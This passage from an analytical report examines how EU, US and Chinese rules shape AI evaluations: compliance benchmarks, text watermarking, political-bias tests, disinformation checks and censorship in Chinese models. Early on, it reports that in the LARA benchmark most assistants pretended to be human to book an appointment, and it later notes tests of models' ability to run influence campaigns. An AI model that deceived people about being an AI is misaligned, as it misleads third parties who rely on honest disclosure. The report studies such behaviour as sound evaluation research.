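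COMPL-AI and LARA define failure differently. In COMPL-AI, a poor answer lowers an average but does not count as a violation, and the team says it cannot translate the average into a finding about compliance until official standards exist. LARA gives each run a pass or a fail, and a single unlawful act fails the run, however good the behaviour before it.

The difference between COMPL-AI and LARA is clearest on the duty that both cover, disclosing that a system is an AI. In COMPL-AI's test, nine of the 12 models scored 0.89 or more for admitting to being an AI when asked. In LARA, a user asks an assistant to pretend to be human to book a dental appointment, and most runs ended in a violation. LARA's models are two years newer, so age does not explain the worse result. A model can answer a direct question honestly and still deceive a receptionist when its user tells it to. *EU-Agent-Bench*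 falls between the two because it gives agents harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully.

Researchers have also tested whether models can judge compliance themselves. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a model write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems and asked legal experts to rate how likely each system was to comply. On a five-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' median for all but seven extracts. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, so no model could have matched all of them.

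### Marking AI-generated content

Most of the Act leaves the choice of technique to the developer, but Article 50(2) comes close to requiring a specific one. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to those already on the market.

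One way to mark a file as AI-made is to attach a signed record of its origin, which also reveals any later tampering. The main standard for this is C2PA. But a screenshot of the file won't include the record. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content, such as changes to an image too slight for people to see.

Text has no pixels to alter, so a text watermark changes the choice of words. In a method published in 2023 by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before the model picks each word, and the model slightly favours green words. Anyone who knows the rule can count the green words and calculate how unusual the total is:

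z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green words, T is the number of words in the text, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has a z of 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts would reach by chance. If someone then paraphrases the text so that only half of it keeps the bias, the count falls to about 115. About one in 50 ordinary texts reaches that count, so a teacher could not safely accuse a student on that evidence.

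The EU has a separate code of practice for marking AI-generated content. More than 187 participants helped draft it, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the code generally requires signatories to combine signed records with watermarks because no single technique is good enough. The marks should survive screenshots and deliberate attempts to remove them. Tools that try to recognise AI content without relying on a mark remain optional because the drafters thought them too immature.

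The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. No current technique meets all four criteria, according to the news media standards body IPTC (2026). A fact-checker may have to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together or to provide a public way to find the right one.

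Basic research on text watermarking came before the duty in the Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024. Guldimann and colleagues cite watermarking work from 2022 and 2023. They also built a test of whether a watermark survives paraphrasing, but none of the 12 models they evaluated had a watermark to test.

Adoption has grown since. The Commission's first list of signatories to the marking code named more than 180 organisations, though some may only publish AI content and not generate it. OpenAI signed, and Yicai reports that it uses both C2PA and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google. OpenAI has extended both to audio and plans to add text later. The Act's influence is easier to see in this deployment than in the invention of watermarks. The AI Office commissioned expert studies of marking techniques, and the code encourages signatories to fund more research.

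The EU is not the only government to require marking, however:

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | AI Act, Article 50 | Labelling measures of 2025 | AI Transparency Act |
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Generated text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required in file metadata; watermarks encouraged | Required |
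| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | Content that could confuse the public | Providers must offer users the option |

China's rules also require online platforms to check uploaded files for hidden marks and label the content accordingly. California's law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and requires them to offer a free detection tool. California lawmakers postponed its start to the day the EU duty began, so nobody can tell from the timing of a company's new image watermark which of the two laws prompted it. Text is a better test because California's law does not cover it, so that law would not be the reason if American companies started to watermark the text their chatbots write.

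## Political neutrality and disinformation research in the United States and Europe

A watermark can show that a chatbot wrote an article, but not whether the article is false or one-sided. The Trump administration worries mainly about one-sidedness, particularly in chatbots that lean left. European regulators worry more about false information, especially before elections.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

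The First Amendment leaves little room for a ban on biased chatbots, so President Trump used the government's purchasing power instead. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

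The order doesn't apply to companies that don't sell to the government, and it advises officials to be "hesitant" about regulating models on the private market. It lets vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing instructions in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually called M-26-04, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies buying a language model must now ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this, so these minimum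 requirements give them little reason to run new tests.

Agencies that think they need more can also request the results of bias tests and the method behind them. OMB gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example method. A prompt pair consists of the same kind of request made from two opposing sides, which lets a tester compare how well the model serves each.

Agencies can also ask about changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, including those of China, the EU and California. A developer that trained a model to decline political questions for its Chinese filing might therefore have to disclose this to a US agency that asks, if the same model is for sale.

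A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. But Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy doubts that the government will use these powers. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), she objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her main example is xAI's Grok, which the government kept using after civil society groups complained that it had promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points.

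### The contract terms get weaker

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 trying to write the principles into its terms. Its March draft named DEI as an example of forbidden dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological content, although state laws increasingly require such tests. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI, but according to the law firm Jenner & Block, it listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, such as by selecting training data. It also let the government test models at any time with benchmarks it did not have to show the contractor in advance.

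Companies objected that they could not promise neutrality. A contractors' coalition, quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), pointed out that firms reselling another company's model have little control over its answers. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts.

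GSA conceded much of this. Under the clause that took effect on 19 October 2026, contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the ban on embedding partisan judgements was removed. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors must also report any material change that makes a model more biased or less truthful within seven days.

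The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. On 20 October it sent its purchasing staff templates based on the two principles and reminded them that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). However, each part of the department may adapt the templates' wording to the purchase, so a vendor could face different demands from two federal customers for the same model.

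These terms could create a market for political bias tests. The duty to report changes is especially likely to do so, because a company can't report that its model has become more biased unless it measures bias regularly. If GSA keeps its own benchmarks secret, as the June draft allowed, vendors will have to guess what they contain and will probably prepare by running many different tests, including the two OpenAI and Anthropic have already published.

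### Two ways of measuring political bias

OpenAI's test of October 2025 has about 500 prompts on its 100 topics. On immigration, for instance, the most liberal prompt complains about "racist border militarization" and the most conservative one about an invasion. Besides unjustified refusals, the test penalises a model that:

- dismisses the user's opinion
- amplifies the user's opinion
- presents a political view as its own
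- covers only one side when the user didn't ask for that.

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people ask about things other than politics. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so up to 250,000 responses a day could still show such signs.

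Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. This could mean that the models lean left, or that the liberal prompts were more provocative, since nobody can match the strength of two political insults exactly.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican policies on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides equally well. If a model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, it got a low score for even-handedness.

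| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic used system prompts where they were publicly available, and Claude's included an instruction to be even-handed. GPT-5 had no such instruction, so differences between the models themselves may explain little of its five- or six-point gap behind the Claude models.

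The results also depend on which model does the grading. GPT-5's grades matched Claude's on 92 per cent of individual judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85 per cent agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* shows that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes graded Llama as even-handed when it gave one side a proper answer and the other only a vague reply that the issue was complicated. Claude graded this as unequal treatment, which seems right, since a user who asks for an essay is unlikely to be satisfied with such a reply.

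Because each topic contributes only nine pairs, a serious bias on one topic can have little effect on the average. A model that always favoured one side on abortion but was otherwise perfect would still score 99.3 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that it weighted every topic equally, regardless of how much voters care about it.

The two tests can also score the same behaviour differently. Suppose a chatbot eagerly agrees with every angry user, liberal or conservative. It treats both sides alike, so it could do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, but OpenAI's test would penalise it for amplifying users' views. Anthropic separately reports how often a model mentions opposing perspectives. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of its responses, the highest share of any model tested.

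Both companies count refusals as a fault, whereas China's official test requires models to refuse some political questions. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 per cent, and Grok 4 almost never refused. Both companies' tests focus on American politics.

By September 2026, Anthropic's test had become too easy to separate its best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from requests to write funny stories with a political message or to persuade the user.

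Sun Media's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見* (2026), from Taiwan, reports a Washington Post analysis of chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, and never gave only the right-leaning view.

These results do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because a model may write equally good essays for both parties but lean left when a user simply asks about an issue. A government buyer who cares about bias in those direct answers would learn little from a high score on prompt pairs.

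### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues object in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that no model can be neutral. They argue that bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and the way people use a model, and that people disagree about what neutrality means. Even choosing between "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" means taking a side. Hickok adds that models tend to repeat the views most common in their data.

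Fisher and colleagues reply to their own objection by proposing eight ways to approximate neutrality, such as presenting several reasonable views or being open about a model's bias. Another is refusing to answer, which treats everyone equally if the model does it consistently, but the user learns nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have in effect rejected refusal as a general solution. That is reasonable for a product that people use to learn about politics, but it is also a judgement about what neutrality requires.

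I find the reply convincing as far as comparisons go.

A tester doesn't need a perfectly neutral model to show that Llama 4 treated the two parties less equally than Gemini did. OpenAI's scale is also comparative, since even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

Comparisons of this kind are less useful where one side is wrong on the facts. If a tester paired a request to argue that vaccines cause autism with a request to argue that they don't, a model that helped both sides equally would be even-handed but not truth-seeking. This problem arises in practice. Grok scored 96 per cent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, yet Hickok's examples concern false and inflammatory claims. Prompt pairs come close to measuring the order's principle of ideological neutrality but barely measure its principle of truth-seeking.

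### Did the order prompt the tests?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic begins training Claude on traits related to political balance |
| February 2024 | Google suspends Gemini's images of people after it produces inaccurate historical pictures |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 calls for AI free from ideological bias |
| February 2025 | Anthropic first reports results from paired prompts |
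| July 2025 | Executive Order 14319 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its test |
| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its automated test |
| December 2025 | OMB suggests prompt pairs in M-26-04 |

Anthropic's work on political balance began before Executive Order 14319. By the company's account, it has trained models on related traits since early 2024, when Joe Biden was president. One trait was discussing politics without being identifiable as liberal or conservative. Anthropic published its first results from paired prompts five months before the order. That was only a month after the earlier order described in AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*, but a month is a short time to design a test, run it and publish the results.

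Academic interest in chatbots' political leanings predates any American purchasing rule on political neutrality. In January 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte reported that ChatGPT leaned towards environmentalist and left-libertarian positions. They had asked for its views on 630 political statements, many of them from German and Dutch websites that help voters choose a party.

The order may have had more influence on what the companies published and when. Both released detailed tests within four months of the order, and Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's announcement as a response to a growing campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had previously relied on a manual version of its test, and the order gave it a good reason to build a larger one that outsiders could check. OpenAI says its test took months of work, so that work may have started before July.

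Anthropic could also have influenced OMB. The agency recommended prompt pairs four weeks after Anthropic published 1,350 of them, and its staff may have chosen a method that already existed. But the idea is also implicit in the order, which criticizes one model for refusing to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other races. Google's trouble with Gemini probably influenced both the government and developers. The order cites a model that changed the race of historical figures, and developers would have wanted to avoid a similar embarrassment whatever the government did.

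Anthropic's later behaviour suggests that federal sales are not its only motive. It continued to report even-handedness in September 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court for designating it a supply-chain risk. Trump had also called the company "woke", which gave it a political reason to publish good scores even if it sold nothing to the Pentagon.

There is also little sign so far that the campaign against DEI has stopped Anthropic from testing for demographic bias, which Baker Botts feared might happen. The September card includes a standard test of whether a model avoids unsupported guesses, such as that the older of two people is the forgetful one. Mythos 5.1 correctly declined to guess on every question that lacked enough information. A company with more federal business might be more cautious about such testing.

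### Cancelled grants and deleted words

The US government has much more direct power over university research because it funds a large part of it. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation announced that it was ending grants that did not fit its priorities, including grants on misinformation and disinformation. It argued that such research could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. In an order on his first day back in office, Trump had similarly accused the previous administration of censoring Americans under the pretext of fighting misinformation.

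NSF named the subject, withdrew the money and gave a reason connected with speech. For researchers who depended on these grants, this was a very clear case of steering. The amount of research lost is harder to determine, because in June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore cancelled grants to University of California researchers, and some other researchers may have found private money.

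American misinformation research was already in difficulty before the grant cancellations. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading centre, shrank drastically in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in August 2024. A fall in American publications after 2025 would therefore not prove that the cancelled grants caused it.

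A comparison with Europe would help, since European researchers lost the same data but not their NSF grants:

effect of the cuts ≈ (US after − US before) − (Europe after − Europe before)

Each term is a number of papers per year. If American output fell by 30 and European output by 10, the estimated loss would be 20. The method assumes that output in the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the cancellations, which is doubtful because the EU has since given researchers new rights to platforms' data. Papers also take a year or more to appear, so the first counts after the cancellations would mostly include work already under way.

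In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so the deletions wouldn't stop anyone from testing for misinformation, but they could affect companies that use NIST's documents as a checklist. NIST's 2024 guide to generative AI, a companion to the framework, lists "information integrity" as one of 12 risks.

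Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had also changed its instructions to partners of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked with companies and universities on testing. According to the magazine, a new research agreement no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped language on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. The report is good evidence of what officials wanted, but does not show that the partners changed their research. The institute got a new name and new priorities, and later tested Chinese models for political censorship.

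Companies have continued to research political deception despite all this. Anthropic's election test has 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests based on real usage. In September 2026, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67 per cent of the harmful requests safely and refused none of the harmless ones. It did less well in long conversations, where 90 per cent of its responses were appropriate. Anthropic added the long conversations only in July, with its model Claude Opus 5, more than a year after NSF cancelled its grants. The American midterm elections in November 2026 are one obvious reason for the timing.

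European law may also influence this research. Anthropic tests whether its models can run online influence campaigns and compares the results with a threshold for "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks named in the EU's code of practice. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough to raise concern, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the campaign's targets were simulated. Companies studied persuasion before the code existed, so the matching name shows only that the EU influenced how Anthropic organises and reports this work.

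### Europe's rules on disinformation and elections

The EU has no general ban on disinformation. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes". OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million such users, enough to meet the threshold. A code on disinformation, which joined the Act's framework in July 2025, adds voluntary commitments such as cooperation with fact-checkers.

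The Act also requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks, and the detailed rules for non-public data took effect in October 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In the United States, by contrast, officials treat much of the same research as a threat to free speech.

In March 2024, before the European Parliament elections, the European Commission published guidelines that explicitly covered generative AI. They recommended that large platforms test their systems for election risks and measure how accurately they answer questions about voting. The guidelines were not binding, but they were specific enough to build a benchmark from.

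In the autumn of 2023, two European non-profits, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong dates and invented scandals. The guidelines came later, so they could not have prompted this test, though its results could have influenced them. The Digital Services Act was already in force, however, and the two groups used their results to argue that it should cover chatbots.

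A second test shows how European and American ideas of a good answer can conflict. In the spring of 2024, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, asked popular chatbots how to vote in the European elections and found many mistakes. When the group repeated the test, Google's Gemini declined to answer, which the group preferred to a false answer. That preference is sensible for a question about a registration deadline, because a voter who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, while one who gets the wrong date may lose the chance to vote. But the same refusal could count against Gemini in a test like OpenAI's.

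European tests of political bias also need a different design. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters and asked them which party to choose. The chatbots chose either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA in 56 per cent of cases, whatever the voter's views. Anthropic's method would be awkward here because the 15 parties then in the Dutch parliament would produce 105 pairs for each request (15 × 14 / 2), compared with one pair in a two-party system.

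The authority's test is better evidence of legal influence than most because a regulator carried it out. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the EU has postponed those rules. The voting websites that Hartmann and colleagues used were matching voters with parties long before the Act.

European research money has mostly gone instead to helping journalists and fact-checkers recognise false content. The EU-funded PHEME project, which began in 2014, collected rumours on Twitter that researchers still use to test detection software. In 2021 the Commission invited proposals for "AI to fight disinformation", and one of the resulting projects, vera.ai, began in September 2022 to develop tools for detecting manipulated images, video and text. ChatGPT launched two months later, so these grants cannot have been a response to chatbots. They gave European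 teams the staff and data to study AI-generated disinformation when it became common.

Public broadcasters would have reason to test chatbots even without any law on disinformation, because they worry that chatbots will misquote them and take their audiences. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an assessment of about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 18 countries found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers.

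An American company that sells one model in both markets may have to choose between these expectations or build a different version for each. If it makes its chatbot refuse questions about European elections to satisfy the Commission, M-26-04 allows an American agency to ask about the change. The simplest solution is to limit the refusals to European users or to questions about voting procedures. Developers who do that will need separate tests for each market.

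## Measuring political censorship in Chinese models from outside China

China's content rules apply to services for the mainland public, but anyone abroad can download many of the models behind those services. Researchers outside China have therefore started to measure what these models won't discuss.

China's rules gave foreign researchers something to study, but the release of a widely used model seems to have prompted them to study it. The Interim Measures date from 2023, yet in *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found only one relevant set of test questions on topics sensitive in China. They wrote their own after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones.

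### How the tests work

The safest way to choose topics is to start from records of actual censorship. Naseh and colleagues used 1,965 articles that the news site China Digital Times had archived and that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, took 145 questions from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. Questions chosen this way depend little on researchers' guesses about what Beijing dislikes, but the results describe the most sensitive topics rather than ordinary use.

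Some questions about China are unsafe to answer in any country. Many prompts in the one dataset that Naseh and colleagues found were of this kind, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83 per cent of the 1,156 prompts as a result. The researchers therefore kept only prompts that three American models treated as safe and that R1 censored.

Results also depend on how researchers access the model, because DeepSeek's own service has filters that the model itself lacks. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through this service in early 2025 and sometimes received only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Filters in the official app can also interrupt or overwrite an answer (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026). Researchers who download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them on their own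 servers avoid these filters, so any restriction they still find is in the model.

The last step is to classify each answer as a refusal, an evasion, an official position or a factual answer. The categories overlap. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model's answer was both an official position and an evasion, because it described the government as managing the internet lawfully to create a clean space and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

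### From refusals to official answers

Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study compared four Chinese models with five American ones, asking each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent.

The Chinese models also made more serious errors. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Only 8 per cent of Baichuan's answers were completely inaccurate, perhaps because it refused the questions it would have got wrong. Baichuan would therefore look worse than DeepSeek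 in a study that counted only refusals, but better in one that counted only errors.

Three of these four Chinese models date from 2023, and newer ones behave differently. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to at least 25 models, ten of them Chinese, for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often endorsed official positions instead. They did not always do so. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, and cited United Nations documentation.

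The German company Aleph Alpha found a similar mixture in September 2026, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). On 967 sensitive topics, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 per cent of cases. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

China's official test may be one reason for the move away from refusals, since it limits wrongful refusals and so gives developers good reason to teach a model an acceptable answer. This move makes censorship harder for foreign researchers to measure. Pan and Xu could find refusals largely by searching short answers for stock phrases, but someone has to judge whether a fluent paragraph repeats the official view.

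Results also depend on the test setup. Ozerov found that Chinese models typically leaned less towards Beijing when they ran inside coding-agent software. When he allowed only yes or no answers, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the test expected. A score from one chat test is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave elsewhere.

### Downloaded weights and distilled models

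Naseh and colleagues found that R1 remained restricted even when people ran it privately. They collected 10,030 English prompts that it censored. In 97.3 per cent of these cases R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. Either way, it skipped the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers.

Those prompts can't show how often R1 censors, because the team selected them for being censored. A second set, with 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, gives a better estimate. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories. The lowest rate was 67 per cent, on the Great Leap Forward.

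Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. The six distilled versions of R1 that DeepSeek released censored only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the 10,030 prompts. To test whether distillation could pass on more censorship, Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5 per cent), while its scores in maths and science barely fell. Whether a distilled model inherits the restrictions therefore seems to depend on whether its training examples include censored answers.

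This would also explain a newer result reported by Albergotti (2026) in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The American company CTGT distilled a model for financial work from DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, and found that the new model had not inherited the censorship. But CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not say why the restrictions had disappeared.

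Some traces of censorship can survive distillation. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) got a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to list the topics it should avoid. The list was mostly in Chinese and, much like Article 4 of the Interim Measures, included harm to national security and anything that could damage China's image. Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models only in English, so the very low censorship rates they found may understate what Chinese speakers would encounter.

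Developers who adapt the Chinese weights directly have a harder task, because the restrictions are already in the weights. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official guidance from them. Ozerov found that some adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen leaned less towards Beijing, although the original lean could reappear.

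### Taiwan in two languages

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring reflects a Taiwanese view. To pass a question, a model must acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, avoid phrases such as "province of China", and not evade the question.

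| Model | Country | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5/10 | 6/10 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5/10 | 6/10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5/10 | 1/10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 2/10 | 1/10 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0/10 | 0/10 |
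| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0/10 | 0/10 |

All six Chinese models failed, but so did nine of the other 11, because passing required ten out of ten in both languages. The scores are more useful than the pass/fail results because they show a large gap between the best American models and most of the Chinese ones, with some overlap in the middle.

Ko also argues that Chinese models did worse in English, and suspects deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. The data are too thin for this. Only three of the six did worse in English, two of them by a single question. Ko reports that DeepSeek Chat's gap is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but that figure comes from an approximation that works badly on small samples. The model passed four questions only in Chinese and none only in English, so an exact test gives

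p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

which is not significant. Ko's claim that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages doesn't match the paper's own results either, which show a difference for 12.

Ozerov found the opposite pattern in a much larger test. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much wider for Chinese models. Answers in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, were also slightly more favourable than those in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Ko's use of Traditional Chinese may therefore have made the Chinese models look milder in Chinese than they would to a mainland user.

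### The US government's evaluations

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, to examine Chinese models for censorship and "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. The newest DeepSeek model tested, V3.1, did so at a rate of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

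CAISI's score is the average share of official talking points that a model's answers agree with. If evaluators listed five talking points for a question and the answer agreed with two, the score for that question would be 40 per cent. CAISI calls the results censorship rates, but they mainly measure propaganda. A flat refusal agrees with no talking points, so a model that refused every question could look uncensored.

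The most recent model with a published score is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, as many as the most censored DeepSeek model, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since the first report, so these figures can't show whether Kimi was worse than DeepSeek V3.1.

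CAISI kept testing Chinese models in 2026 but stopped publishing political results. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers only capability and cost. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) also covers security and safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but has no section on politics. CAISI's most recent assessment of a Chinese model was of Kimi K3 in July, with Britain's AI Security Institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrates on hacking.

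In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about the omission in a letter to the commerce secretary and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all (Khanna, 2026). Earlier results had also been delayed. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

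China's content rules did not loosen between the releases of Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3. CAISI had censorship to measure because of those rules, but American officials decided whether to release the results outside government.

### Regulation or training data?

A Chinese model might avoid a topic because the law requires it, because its training data contained little about the topic, because the user wrote in Chinese, or because its developer had other reasons for caution. Pan and Xu tried to separate these causes. All the models they tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so language alone can't explain that gap.

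The researchers also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that people can discuss publicly in China. The gap in refusals between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on these questions. If weaker technology or more cautious customers explained the refusals, the Chinese models should have refused these questions too. Training data could still explain part of this pattern, because decades of censorship have removed the most sensitive events from the Chinese internet.

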